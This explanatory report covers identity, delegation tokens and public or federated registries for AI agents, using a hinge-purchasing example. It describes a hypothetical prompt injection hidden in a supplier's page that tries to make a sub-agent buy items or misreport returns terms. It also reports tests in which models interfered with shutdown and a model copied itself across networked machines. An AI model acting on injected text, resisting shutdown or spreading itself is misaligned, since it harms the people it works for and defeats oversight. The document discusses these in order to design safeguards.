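|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | Joinery firm | Joinery firm | Joinery firm |
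| Who is acting | Purchasing agent | Sub-agent, for the purchasing agent | Purchasing agent |
| Scope | Find suppliers; buy cabinet hinges for up to £900 | Read delivery and returns terms | Place one order for £860 |
| Who accepts it | Identity provider, in exchange for a narrower token | The nine suppliers | The cheapest supplier |
| Expiry | 11:00 | 10:00 | 10:05 |

When the purchasing agent starts the sub-agent, it sends its own token to the identity provider and asks for one with narrower permissions. RFC 8693, another IETF standard, defines this exchange. The provider refuses any request that is broader or longer-lasting than the original grant. RFC 8693 leaves this check to the provider, so a careless provider could give the sub-agent the full right to buy. The new token still names the joinery firm as principal, but it lists the sub-agent as the current actor and the purchasing agent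 as the previous one, so whoever receives the token can follow the chain.

Narrowing also hides the firm's £900 limit from the supplier, because the supplier's token shows only the £860 the agent has already agreed to pay.

Signed identifiers help most when an agent goes wrong. Suppose one of the nine suppliers' pages contains hidden instructions to buy 500 drawer handles, and the sub-agent tries to follow them. If the payment connector requires a token, it will refuse the purchase because the sub-agent's token doesn't include the right to pay, even though the model failed to resist the attack. But the hidden text could instead lead the sub-agent to report falsely that the supplier accepts returns. The token wouldn't prevent the purchasing agent from relying on that report and placing an order, because the order would be within the purchasing agent's authority.

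The original mistake, an order for 400 hinges of the wrong size at £860, also satisfies every condition in the table. The token shows that the identity provider vouched for a grant from the joinery firm, with these limits and this expiry time, but not that the owner understood the grant or that the order matches what the owner intended.

Another weakness of ordinary tokens is that anyone who obtains one can use it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, recommends protocols that tie a token to its rightful holder. One of them, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, links the token to a key and requires a fresh signature made with that key on each request, so a thief would need both the token and the key.

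The supplier must also trust the identity provider. This is easy inside one company, because the same managers control the accounts and the systems that accept them. But a supplier that has never heard of the joinery firm's provider gains little from that provider's signature, just as a browser gains little from a certificate from an authority it doesn't recognise.

### What 30 agents disclosed

Most agents in the 2025 AI Agent Index gave websites much less than this. Staufer and colleagues recorded the following as of 31 December 2025.

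| Finding | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that an AI is acting | 21 |
| Published, stable User-Agent names and IP address ranges | 7 |
| User-Agent names like those of the Chrome browser, with home or local IP addresses | 6 |
| Support for watermarks on generated media | 3 |
| Cryptographic signatures on web requests | 1 |

Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests, using RFC 9421 and a published public key. The figure of 21 is based on documentation, so some of those agents may have identified themselves in practice. Enterprise platforms generally left disclosure to the customer, so the joinery firm, not the platform, would have had to tell the supplier that it was dealing with an agent. The Index also counts products, not visits, so it doesn't measure what share of agent traffic was signed, and a single popular product could account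 for much of that traffic.

Under an older convention, a website uses a file called robots.txt to list the pages that programs may visit, and it can set separate rules for particular programs. The developers of six agents said that their crawlers, which collect pages in bulk, respect the file. Agents that carry out a user's task often ignore it. For 16 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no clear statement about robots.txt, CAPTCHAs or how the agent accesses the web.

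Connections to tools were further along. Twenty of the 30 agents supported the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools that mainly uses OAuth to authorise access. If the hinge platform's search tool used MCP, it could therefore request a token using existing technology. The agent opened the supplier's website as any shopper would, and that site had no such arrangement with the platform.

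These figures are about a year old, but NIST described the same difficulty in August 2026, writing that businesses dealing with consumers' agents may struggle to tell an agent from a human.

Some operators have a commercial reason not to identify their agents. An agent that compares prices and buys the cheapest hinges ignores advertisements and offers to upgrade, and Flanagan notes that this threatens some existing business models. If shops used identifiers to block agents or charge them more, honest operators would lose out to those that hide what their agents are. Signing would spread faster if signed agents got something in return, such as access to sites that block unknown programs.

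### NIST's work, from shared passwords to ten tenets

NIST began with agents inside organisations. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, published in February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents. Their candidates included OAuth, OpenID Connect, MCP and SPIFFE, a framework that issues cryptographic identities to running programs. They also asked the public about many of the hard problems, such as whether an agent's identity should last for one task or stay fixed, whether it should be tied to particular hardware, software or an organisation, and how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action.

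Security specialists favour "least privilege", which means giving each program only the access it needs. The paper raises the question of how to determine those needs for an agent whose actions are not fully predictable. If all nine suppliers had no stock, the purchasing agent would need to try a tenth. A token limited to the nine named shops would prevent this, while a token for any shop would give a hijacked agent access to more shops. The paper also identifies a risk from combining data, since a user may have the right to see each of several documents but not the summary an agent could assemble from them.

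Booth and colleagues limited the first phase to organisations that control both their agents and the systems those agents use. They left external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work. This was a sensible start because the standards are most mature there, but it excluded the hinge supplier's problem.

The August post, by Fisher and Galluzzo, described how people were sharing their own passwords with agents in the meantime. An agent that logs in as the joinery firm's owner can do everything the owner can do, and nobody can tell from the account records which of them did it. Developers who run agents on their own computers, under their own accounts, create the same confusion. Others give agents API keys, long strings that let a program use a service. Anyone who copies a key can use it, and NIST found that people often leave keys unprotected in settings files and logs.

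The post recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials and tying them to the person or system operating it. Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, gives a working rule in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026). An agent that does a job for the business, such as sorting support tickets, acts under its own identity. An agent that does a task for a particular person does too, but each request also carries that person's identity. The agent can then do only what both it and the person are allowed to do, and the logs show both names. Thakker would also keep secrets away from the agent by having an intermediate program add them to each request. He warns that if this program uses one shared credential, every agent looks the same in the logs.

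The post explains how human approval can fail as a safeguard. Attackers send a victim repeated login prompts until the victim approves one to make them stop. An agent that asks permission for every step can similarly get its user into the habit of clicking "allow". The joinery firm's token would then record an approval that the owner never thought about. Broader grants mean fewer prompts but give the agent more room for error. The post mentions a "flight plan" as one approach, in which the user approves a set of actions at once. For the hinges, this could mean a single approval of one order, under £900, for delivery by the 20th. That seems better than nine separate prompts, provided the plan is short enough for the owner to read. If the plan also included the hinge size, the owner could notice the error before the agent paid.

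On 27 October 2026 NIST published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, by Harold Booth and three co-authors. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the tenets drew on more than 600 responses to the February paper and cover consumer as well as enterprise uses. Under the tenets, each agent is an accountable identity, separate from the people it works for but traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, with humans involved when the stakes are higher. Its actions should be logged in a tamper-evident record that the agent cannot alter.

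The tenets also separate what an agent is allowed to do from what it decides to try. Fixed rules outside the model would determine whether a payment goes through, however persuasive the model's reasons for making it. This is one part of the defence against a "confused deputy", a program that has real authority and is tricked into using it for someone else. The hijacked sub-agent would be a confused deputy if it had the right to pay. Biometric Update reports that NIST expects stopping such attacks to take several tenets together, including delegation and least privilege.

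NIST acknowledges that today's standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. In March the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains OpenID Connect, had similarly described a gap between the fine-grained results people expect from identity systems and what the systems' builders have implemented. The tenets are therefore more a specification for future work than a description of products a company can buy. NIST plans demonstrations in both enterprise and consumer settings, followed by a practice guide with example systems built from commercial products. The consumer demonstrations will matter most to the hinge supplier, because in consumer settings an agent and a service may have no prior relationship.

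### The November meeting of the IETF

Many of the missing pieces fall to the IETF, which held its 127th meeting in San Francisco in November 2026. Flanagan, who works on digital identity and took part, describes agent identification as a recurring theme. It came up in the OAuth working group and in WIMSE, a working group on the identity of programs that run across several systems. It was also the subject of AUDIT, an exploratory session on delegation and on tracing what agents do. The IETF uses such sessions to find out whether a problem is ready for standards work.

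At a joint meeting, the OAuth and WIMSE groups also discussed an assumption built into OAuth. Each program that asks for access has a client identifier, but engineers have not always been precise about whether it refers to the software or to one running copy. This rarely matters for a calendar app, since every copy does much the same thing. But if two firms' purchasing agents used the same client identifier, a supplier that blocked one for bad orders would also block the other.

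Sub-agents make the question harder. When the hinge agent's sub-agent opens a supplier's page, the supplier might want to know which software is running, which agent started it, or whether the joinery firm approved. Flanagan argues that these are not all questions of identity and that not everyone in a transaction needs every answer. She expects that deciding when to use the new mechanisms and what information to send will be at least as hard as designing them. She particularly worries that details exchanged to establish trust in an agent could let different services piece together what its user has been doing.

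She thinks the most compelling reason to identify an agent is to work out who is liable when something goes wrong. The hinge supplier can trace a signature to a key, then use a published directory to trace the key to a domain. The supplier would still have to find out which person or company behind that domain is liable for the order.

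## The case for a public register that names a responsible person

Supporters of a public register argue that an identifier helps an injured party only if it leads to someone who can be held legally responsible. Suppose the joinery firm's bank reverses the £860 payment after the hinges have left the warehouse, and nobody answers the supplier's emails. The order's signature leads the supplier to a domain, which might belong to a large company, a student or a business that closed last month. To make a claim, the supplier needs a person or company that a court will recognise.

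States already require registration before a company can trade, a car can use a public road or a ship can sail abroad, as Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI*. Registration identifies an owner who can be held responsible for a collision, even though it doesn't prevent one. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) argues that most work on governing AI concerns which rules to have, but that law must also supply the infrastructure that makes rules work, such as registration for agents. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), which she wrote with Andrew Koh, adds that private arrangements need the same infrastructure. For instance, a credit rating agency could not function without a legal way to identify the businesses it rates.

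Agents are harder to count than companies, cars or ships, so anyone designing a register of agents must first decide what each entry would represent.

### What counts as one agent

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) opens with a story set in 2030. A householder lets an AI assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a service built on another company's model and sends small open-source agents to inspect nearby routers. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist. According to the logs, something that identified itself as a particular build of the assistant approved one of the connections, but nobody admits to running it. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib ask how many AI actors the story contains.

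The hinge order raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. The purchasing agent and its sub-agent might count as one agent because they share a task, or as two because each has its own instructions. If the platform had started a separate sub-agent for each of the nine suppliers, there might be ten agents. Counting models instead doesn't help, because a single task can use models from several companies, and thousands of unrelated customers can use the same model.

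It is also hard to tell whether an agent remains the same one over time. The purchasing agent runs for four minutes and stops. Next week's order starts a new instance, which may load the old one's memory. The platform might replace the model in June, rewrite the standing instructions in July and clear the memory in August. Nothing of the original would remain, yet no single change obviously created a new agent. Arbel and colleagues compare this to the Ship of Theseus, whose crew gradually replaces every plank.

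Copying an AI agent has no close parallel among people or companies. Someone can copy only the model, the model with its instructions, or the entire history of a conversation, and each copy then develops separately. Blycha and colleagues describe a test by Anthropic, published in October 2026, in which an openly available model spread to all eight machines on a network in four of five trials. Anthropic had made the break-in step trivially easy, so the test showed little about how well the model could break into real networks. But each generation left notes for the next, and later generations became better at setting themselves up on new hardware. A register that listed each copy separately would not show how the copies were connected.

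Arbel and colleagues distinguish two reasons the law might count agents. The first is to connect each action to a human who can answer for it, which they call thin identity. The second is to penalise agents themselves, which requires dividing copies and sub-agents into lasting units with stable goals. They call this thick identity. They think the law will eventually need both because no owner can watch everything an agent does. Similarly, when a shop worker attacks a customer, the law can punish the worker as well as the shop, and often only the worker could have prevented the attack.

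They illustrate thick identity with twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whichever twin misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If each twin is happy as long as either of them succeeds, Anna can accept the punishment while Betty keeps the money, and the law has to treat them as one. Likewise, penalties for agents would work only if the law drew the boundaries between agents to match their goals.

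There is little evidence of where those boundaries lie. The paper cites tests by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, in which some models interfered with attempts to shut them down. The models interfered more often when their instructions added that the machine held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models extend their concern for themselves to their copies, but the models may have just been reacting to more dramatic wording.

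For the unpaid supplier, thin identity is enough. It needs a defendant, and it doesn't matter whether one agent or ten placed the order.

### A company that agents run

*How to Count AIs* proposes registering a countable legal entity whose AI agents can change over time. This entity, called an algorithmic corporation or A-corp, would be a company that humans own and AI agents run. It could own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026), the authors' summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, presents the ordinary corporation as the precedent. When businesses grew too sprawling for a responsible party to be identified in law, incorporation gave them a registered name and assets that a claimant could pursue.

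A national register would list each A-corp's number, its human owners and its managers' public keys. The managers could be AI agents. The joinery firm's owner might set up an A-corp, put £2,000 in its account and give the A-corp's main private key to the purchasing agent. The purchasing agent could then issue a token with narrower permissions to its sub-agent.

At the checkout, the purchasing agent would send the order with the A-corp's number and a signature. The supplier's software would look up the number, confirm that the A-corp was in good standing, fetch the current public key and check the signature against it. The register could also list what each key may do, such as buy workshop materials for up to £900 until Friday, in which case an £8,600 order would fail. Arbel and colleagues expect each check to take between 0.1 and 0.3 seconds.

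The cryptography is the same as for a signed web request, but the check now identifies a company with assets. Under the proposal, anything an agent does with a valid credential is legally the A-corp's own act, so the owner could not avoid the bill by arguing that a sub-agent had exceeded its instructions. The same rule would not help the joinery firm with the wrong hinges, because that order would also bind the A-corp.

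The proposal is less clear about who could see the owner's name. It requires owners to identify themselves when they form an A-corp, and describes the link between agents and humans as public. But it also compares the credential to a payment card, where the shop sees only that the card is valid and the bank identifies the holder if legal process requires it. Publishing what each key may do would show suppliers the firm's £900 limit, which a narrow delegation token would hide from them.

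Arbel and colleagues expect some businesses to demand these credentials without any law, because a seller that extends credit wants to know it can recover its money, but they don't think demand alone will be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car has no chance to check credentials beforehand, and a dishonest agent can present false ones. Some buyers and sellers prefer anonymity, and others would rather not look closely because they can't be blamed for what they didn't know. They therefore propose two duties. Agents that take significant actions would have to act through a registered A-corp, and businesses would have to check the credentials of the agents they deal with, as banks check their customers' identities. A business that failed to check could share liability for the harm.

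The paper also claims that A-corps would solve the problem of thick identity by themselves. Agents need money and computing power to achieve anything, so an agent in charge of an A-corp would share control only with agents whose goals matched its own. A-corps that chose the wrong agents would lose their assets and disappear. The survivors would behave like single agents with consistent goals, so fines could deter them. This prediction is about markets that do not yet exist, and it rests mostly on an analogy with human firms. The register would be useful to the supplier even if the prediction were wrong, because an A-corp whose agents had conflicting goals would still have an owner and a bank account.

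### What other proposals would record

Kolt's case for visibility covers more than a register. He surveys measures including monitoring, logs and identifiers that Blycha and colleagues summarise as comparable to business registrations. He also points out that under agency law, a principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends on how much control the principal has over the agent, so an operator could reduce its liability by controlling its agent less. Naming the operator in a register would not by itself solve this problem. Kolt would divide liability among those who design, deploy and use an agent, according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the money to put it right. For the hinge agent, that could mean the model company, the platform and the joinery firm, so a register that fitted his approach would have to list all three.

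Much can remain in dispute even when the defendant is known. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI, accusing it of endangering the public by testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The state didn't need a register to find OpenAI, but the court will still have to decide what precautions the company owed.

In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach (2026) proposes letting operators choose among three levels of registration. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration adds a description of the agent, and the operator receives legal protections in return. Blycha and colleagues list the contents of this description as the agent's function, its responsible deployer, the data it may use and its degree of autonomy. Full registration also requires the operator to post a surety bond, which is money set aside to pay claims, and to accept a dispute-resolution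 contract that both people and software can read. Werbach expects the records to help insurers price an agent's risk. Cheaper or better insurance would then attract more operators to the register without a government mandate.

Blycha and colleagues proposed the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) in November 2026. It would register every agent that does anything of consequence, along with the data it uses in regulated work, and connect each to an identified legal person. It would also attach contracts that software can check. Before the hinge agent paid, software on each side would compare the order with those contracts and allow it, block it or refer it to the owner. Werbach's scheme would deal with a breach afterwards, through the bond and the dispute procedure.

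| | A-corp register | Werbach's tiers | AULA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it would record | Human owners, managers' public keys and possibly what each key may do | An identifier, then a description of the agent and its deployer, then a bond | Each agent, its data, the legal person behind it and the contracts that limit it |
| Who could read it | Businesses could check keys and permissions; the owner's name might require legal process | Insurers, courts and businesses that deal with the agent | The register would omit names and the contents of contracts; only the parties concerned could read the full records |
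| What duty would follow | Agents must register, and businesses must check them | None, unless the operator chooses to join | Agents must register before they can transact, and software must check their authority before they act |

These schemes disclose fewer names than the phrase "public register" suggests. In at least two of them, the supplier might learn only that a responsible person exists and that a court could identify them. That would be enough to sue, but not to check beforehand whether the joinery firm's owner had left other suppliers unpaid. An A-corp's permanent number would partly make up for this, because suppliers could use it to compare their experiences with the A-corp without knowing who was behind it.

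The proposals also differ on whether to use a blockchain, a shared record that no single organisation controls. Werbach favours one. Arbel and colleagues consider its features unhelpful because its best-known uses aim at anonymity and independence from government, and their register aims at the opposite. Blycha and colleagues would accept either a blockchain or an ordinary database, as long as its operator was independent of every company that makes or deploys agents. However, their own company, Nooriam, developed and currently maintains AULA's protocols, so a government that adopted the scheme would rely on Nooriam for specifications, testing and certification. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet measured the economic effect of such a register.

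### What is law and what is still a bill

Current registration laws cover developers and certain systems. New York's RAISE Act registers large AI developers but not agents. California's SB 53 requires developers to assess the risk that a model will evade human control but, as Arbel and colleagues point out, the law doesn't specify how to attribute an evasion when the model is running as millions of instances.

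The European Union's AI Act comes closer. Providers of systems for the high-risk uses listed in its Annex III must register themselves and their systems in an EU database before putting the systems on the market. They must do so even if they have concluded that a particular system isn't high-risk. The EU has since postponed the Act's high-risk duties until December 2027 and August 2028. The hiring agent imagined by Chan and colleagues would probably belong in the database, since the list covers recruitment, but an agent that buys hinges would not. Blycha and colleagues think most agents fall outside the list. The database records only a product and its provider, so a rejected applicant could not use it to find out which company's copy had rejected them.

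The closest US proposal to a register of agents is Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, which he published as a draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced as a bill on 21 July. The *AI AGENT Act Discussion Draft* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) would let each user of a large online platform appoint a "custodial user agent" to manage purchases, posts and account settings. FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents* reports that the draft covered social media, shopping, personal finance and AI services with more than 50 million US users a month.

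Under the draft bill, as summarized by the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026), an agent's provider would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. In July, the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) described the bill as creating an FTC registry for "trusted AI agents". According to CyberScoop, the draft also required providers to link each agent to its human operator's identity, and independent bodies certified by the FTC would vet the providers. The registry would therefore name the provider, and an injured party would go to the provider first.

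The main purpose of the bill is to give consumers a wider choice of agents. Large platforms would have to give authorised agents access "on the same terms as a user", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), but the draft let them refuse a provider that had not registered. The FTC could remove a provider from its list for breaking the rules but, CyberScoop reports, could not stop platforms from dealing with it. None of this would affect a small hinge supplier's website. If the joinery firm had bought from a marketplace with 50 million users, the marketplace might have had a registered provider to contact.

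Wyoming and Tennessee have already gone further and let organisations governed by an algorithm register as legal entities, according to Arbel and colleagues. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) backs a proposal for Delaware to create an "artificial intelligence company", on the grounds that legal form would give damages "a defined target". If a state adopted the A-corp, agents elsewhere would still not have to use it.

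### Short-lived agents, old entries and small firms

Agents are too numerous and too short-lived for anyone to register each one by hand. Suppose a platform has 10,000 customers, each placing 20 orders a day, and every order uses one purchasing agent and one sub-agent. A register of agents would gain 400,000 entries a day. A register of customers' companies would need 10,000 entries in total, and they would change only when an owner or a key did. Computers could handle either register, since browsers already check billions of web certificates a day. Confirming that the owner is real is the slow part, and a register of companies requires it once per owner instead of once per agent.

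AULA registers agents, so it has to handle the larger number. In its plans for military use, each sub-agent would receive a limited credential and an entry beneath the agent that started it, so investigators could trace its actions after it stopped running. These entries would give investigators more detail than an A-corp's entry, but would make the register far larger.

Entries can also go out of date, though they are easiest to keep accurate where a transaction depends on them. If the joinery firm replaced its key and forgot to update the register, its next order would fail and someone would notice. Ownership of an A-corp would not legally change until the register recorded it, which gives a buyer a strong reason to file the change. Descriptions of an agent lack this safeguard. If the platform gave the purchasing agent access to the firm's payroll, an entry that listed only supplier data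 would be wrong, but the hinge orders would still go through. The descriptive parts of Werbach's standard registration would therefore need renewal dates or occasional inspections.

Forming another company just to buy hinges is a lot of work for a twelve-person joinery firm. The firm would need to file documents, protect a private key and keep money in a separate account. The supplier would have to install software to check every agent, and might share liability if it didn't. Arbel and colleagues suggest a lighter version of their rules that covers only high-risk fields such as finance and healthcare, just as banks face stricter identity rules than coffee shops. The Warner draft instead reduces the burden on users by making the provider register, so in the hinge example the register would name the platform. The platform would probably charge for the risk, but it already has lawyers and engineers,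 and the supplier would have a defendant more likely to be able to pay.

### Shell companies

A register can also name someone who cannot in practice be held to account. A person planning fraud could form an A-corp, put £50 in it and abandon it after the first complaint. Company registers already have this weakness. Arbel and colleagues note that Delaware's certificate for forming a limited liability company requires only an office address and the name and address of an agent for receiving legal papers, so the owner can stay unnamed. Their A-corp would require the owner's name, but the named owner might be a friend of the fraudster, a stranger paid for the use of their identity, or someone in a country where a court order has no effect.

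Lynn LoPucki, a law professor, argued in 2018 for banning companies run by algorithms, because he expected them to be most useful to criminals and to move to whichever country regulated them least. Arbel and colleagues reply that an A-corp would still need access to American markets and computing power, and that governments could require registration at those points. They also expect fees and the money tied up in each A-corp to discourage people from creating thousands, and note that AT&T has not set up millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. The comparison with AT&T is weak because a fraudster, unlike a telephone company, wants to avoid being recognised and might willingly pay a small fee to do so.

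Limited liability makes this worse. The A-corp proposal would normally limit an owner's losses to their stake in the A-corp, partly to encourage people to register. Courts could lift the limit if the owner had ordered the wrongdoing, mixed personal money with the A-corp's or left it with too little to cover its risks. But the supplier would have to sue and prove its case, which makes little sense for £860.

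A minimum balance or a bond would help more in a case that small, because the supplier could be paid without anyone having to find the owner. The bond could rise with the amount an agent was allowed to spend, so the joinery firm would set aside less than a company whose agents trade shares. Werbach's scheme is voluntary and requires a bond only for full registration, so an operator who expected to leave bills unpaid could choose a lower level of registration or stay off the register.

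## The case for federated registries and company catalogues

A register of responsible companies would help the hinge supplier after an unpaid order. It would do much less for a purchasing agent that has four minutes to find a supplier, confirm that it has reached the right one and pay. Engineers have designed a second kind of registry for that job, a technical directory that software can search, and many of them believe that no single authority could or should keep it. Operators change their agents too often for one office to maintain a complete list. Whoever kept the list could also favour its own customers, and a failure of the list could affect every agent that relied on it. The alternative is federation, in which many registries, each controlled by its users, accept one another's entries.

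Domain names already work roughly this way. ICANN, a non-profit organisation, coordinates the top of the system, separate operators keep the lists of names for endings such as .com and .uk, and each company manages the names under its own domain.

Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions*, compare five registry designs and conclude that central ones are simpler to run but create single points of failure and dependence on one vendor. Some of the authors helped design the two federated systems they favour, so their paper is a better guide to how the designs work than to which is best. *AgentHub* (2025) leans towards central registries. It notes that nearly all mainstream software package registries are central and predicts that agents will benefit from the same arrangement.

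### What every registry has to do

Suppose the hinge supplier sets up a sales agent that quotes prices and takes orders from buyers' agents. Under Agent2Agent (A2A), Google's protocol for communication between agents, the supplier would write an A2A Agent Card, a small file listing the agent's skills and web address, and put it at a standard location on its own domain. A purchasing agent can read the card in one step, but only if it already has the supplier's domain. In the form that Singh and colleagues describe, the card also has no signature of its own, so a reader can't tell whether the supplier or an intruder last edited it.

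A registry deals with both problems in six steps. The supplier registers by sending the agent's name, address, skills and public key. The registry checks proof that the supplier controls the name, and then publishes the entry. Other agents look up the entry by name or by skill. Before relying on it, they verify its signatures and certificates. If the supplier retires the agent or someone steals its key, the registry revokes the entry and must make sure that everyone who uses the entry finds out.

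The MCP Registry, a central list of tools that use MCP, shows that a registry doesn't need to hold the programs it lists. It stores only descriptions, and the programs stay on existing download sites. A publisher logs in with a GitHub account and, to use a name based on a company's domain, must also place a code in that domain's public records. Applications copy the list at intervals and serve their users from the copy, so they can keep working if the central registry fails briefly.

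### One registration from start to finish

*A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system with three layers. An Agent Root keeps a list of trusted registries, the registries admit agents and publish their details, and resolvers copy those details and answer searches. If the hinge supplier owned the domain hinges.example, its sales agent would register as follows.

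1. The supplier's software generates a private key and a public key.
2. It sends the registry its domain name, the public key and a description that covers the agent's version, web address, protocol and skills.
3. The registry asks it to place a one-time code in the domain's DNS records, the public entries that tell browsers where to find a website. Only someone who controls the domain can do this. If the code doesn't appear, the registry rejects the request.
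4. The registry checks the description and puts it into a standard form.
5. It adds its own ending to the supplier's domain to make a full name, such as hinges.example.atiagent.cn.
6. It links this name to the public key, the version and two certificates, a private one for dealings inside the same organisation or platform and a public one for dealings with outsiders.
7. It prepares the evidence that buyers will need for the levels of checking it supports.
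8. It adds the registration to a transparency log, then publishes the DNS records and two cards describing the agent's skills and trust status.
9. It sends the supplier the name, certificates, cards and log reference.

A transparency log is a public list that its operator can extend but cannot secretly rewrite. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) explains the mathematics for a similar system. The log's software hashes every entry, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until a single "root" hash remains, which the operator signs. To prove that the supplier's entry is among *n* entries, the operator provides log₂(*n*) other hashes, rounded up, which is 20 for a million entries. A buyer combines these with the hash of the supplier's entry, and if the result matches the signed root hash, the entry is in the log. Another proof shows that today's log still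 contains everything in yesterday's. If someone tricked the registry into certifying a false sales agent under the supplier's name, the supplier could find the entry and object.

When the joinery firm's agent searches for cabinet hinges, the resolver leaves out expired and revoked entries and returns the rest. The agent then chooses how much to check. Basic authentication checks the certificates, enhanced authentication also checks the log, and advanced authentication does both and compares the certificate with the domain's DNS records. A firm might accept the basic level for a £5 order but require the advanced level for an £860 order.

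Zhang and colleagues built a prototype and tested it on Alibaba Cloud's agent platform. Registration took 58 milliseconds on average and a search took 25, and the system handled more than 19,000 registrations a second. A platform that started 400,000 agents a day would need fewer than five registrations a second. The designers made these measurements themselves, and 58 milliseconds is too short to include a person editing a DNS record. The ANS draft sets a much lower target of 1,000 registrations an hour, with a median activation time of up to two minutes. ANS registers each version of an agent, not each running instance. Its targets would be far too slow for registering individual purchasing agents that exist for four minutes.

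Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a correctly registered agent may still misuse its tools or break a service's rules. Their design also keeps a single authority, the Root, at the top. If the Root declares a registry malicious, resolvers no longer trust any of its entries, including those of honest suppliers. Most of the authors work at the China Internet Network Information Center or a laboratory associated with it, and they don't settle who would run a Root that governments and companies elsewhere would accept.

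### Four designs compared

The Agent Name Service (ANS), the NANDA Index and ERC-8004 are meant for agents from different organisations. Microsoft Entra Agent ID is a catalogue for a single company's agents.

| | ANS, 2026 draft | NANDA Index | ERC-8004 | Microsoft Entra Agent ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who admits entries | A registration authority, once the applicant proves control of a domain | The registry that signs the agent's index record; organisations can also keep their own lists and have the index point to them | Nobody; anyone can register on the blockchain | Microsoft's agent-building tools add agents automatically |
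| What it records | Domain, version, certificates and each change of status | A short signed pointer to a longer description, called AgentFacts | A numbered token, its owner, a pointer to a description, and feedback | The agent's identity, managed alongside staff and software accounts |
| Who checks it | The authority checks the domain; monitors compare live records with the log; buyers choose their own checks | Outside bodies sign the claims; buyers check the signatures | Clients rate agents, and validators can test their work | The company's administrators and its access rules |
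| How an entry is withdrawn | The authority revokes the certificates and records this in the log | Whoever signed a claim revokes it, or it expires | The owner can change the description, but earlier pointers stay on the blockchain | Administrators use the tools they already have for other accounts |

In *Agent Name Service (ANS)*, Huang, Narajala and colleagues (2025) modelled the original ANS on the domain name system, but built each agent's name from details such as its protocol, skill, provider and version rather than an actual domain. The 2026 draft cuts the name to a version and a real domain, such as ans://v1.0.0.sales.hinges.example. It also separates registration from search, so that competing companies can build search services from the same log. GoDaddy, which sells domain names and employs Courtney, already offers ANS registration, according to its *ANS Developer Documentation*.

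The draft's main example is a payment agent that has to send $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent. The invoicing agent might be an impostor with a similar domain name, or it might belong to the real supplier but have changed since its last security audit. ANS requires a new version number and certificate whenever the software changes. This works only if the supplier declares the change, and the draft leaves proof of what is actually running to future work. Basic registration does little to stop an impostor, who controls the similar domain and could register too. The payer would also need to check the optional link to a legal entity's identification number, or an outside service's score for the agent.

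Updating an agent also creates a practical problem. The draft lets an old and a new version run side by side, so a buyer can finish an order with the old one. GoDaddy's *Building trust at internet scale* describes a stricter rule, under which even a minor update creates a new name and immediately revokes the old identity certificate. This makes it clearer which version is current, but a small correction to the sales agent could interrupt every order in progress.

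NANDA, short for Networked Agents and Decentralized AI, began at MIT. Its index holds at most 120 bytes per agent and points to the AgentFacts document. The supplier can host this document itself, so it can change its sales agent's skills or address without touching the index. Outside bodies sign the claims in AgentFacts as verifiable credentials, a standard format for signed statements. Some of these credentials expire in under five minutes, so a false or outdated claim in one of them soon lapses unless its issuer keeps renewing it. An optional second address for the document helps hide who is reading it, so the joinery firm could compare suppliers without revealing its interest to them. Singh and colleagues report a plan for 15 universities to host copies of the index, so that no single company controls it.

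*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) is a proposed standard for Ethereum, a public blockchain. It describes an identity registry that records where to find each agent, a reputation registry for feedback from the agent's clients, and a validation registry for independent checks of its work. A validator might repeat the agent's task and stake money on the result. In a later version, each identity is a token that its owner can sell. Feedback is attached to the agent's number, so someone who bought the identity of a well-rated agent that sells hinges would also acquire its ratings.

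Each blockchain has one shared copy of the three registries. A participant in the *ERC-8004* discussion thread objected that this would force every agent to register and be searched for in the same way, when the standard could have described an interface for many registries to implement. The system went live in January 2026, but *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no validation registry in operation on the three blockchains it covered up to 13 May. Until one exists, buyers can rely only on feedback from the reputation registry, which lets anyone rate an agent except its owner and operators.

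### Agents that nobody listed

A more immediate reason for companies to keep a catalogue is that their staff start agents without telling anyone. Suppose the joinery firm's office manager connects an agent to the accounts mailbox, using her own password, and tells it to chase late payments. If she leaves and nobody closes her account, the agent may keep writing to customers, and the owner has no list of agents to check. The account records won't help much either, because they can't show whether a person or an agent sent a message, a problem NIST warned about with shared passwords.

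A useful catalogue entry would give the agent's purpose, the employee responsible for it, its tools and permissions, and a review date. When an employee left, the firm could transfer or stop their agents when it closed their accounts. Like a bill of materials, the catalogue would also show which agents used a faulty component.

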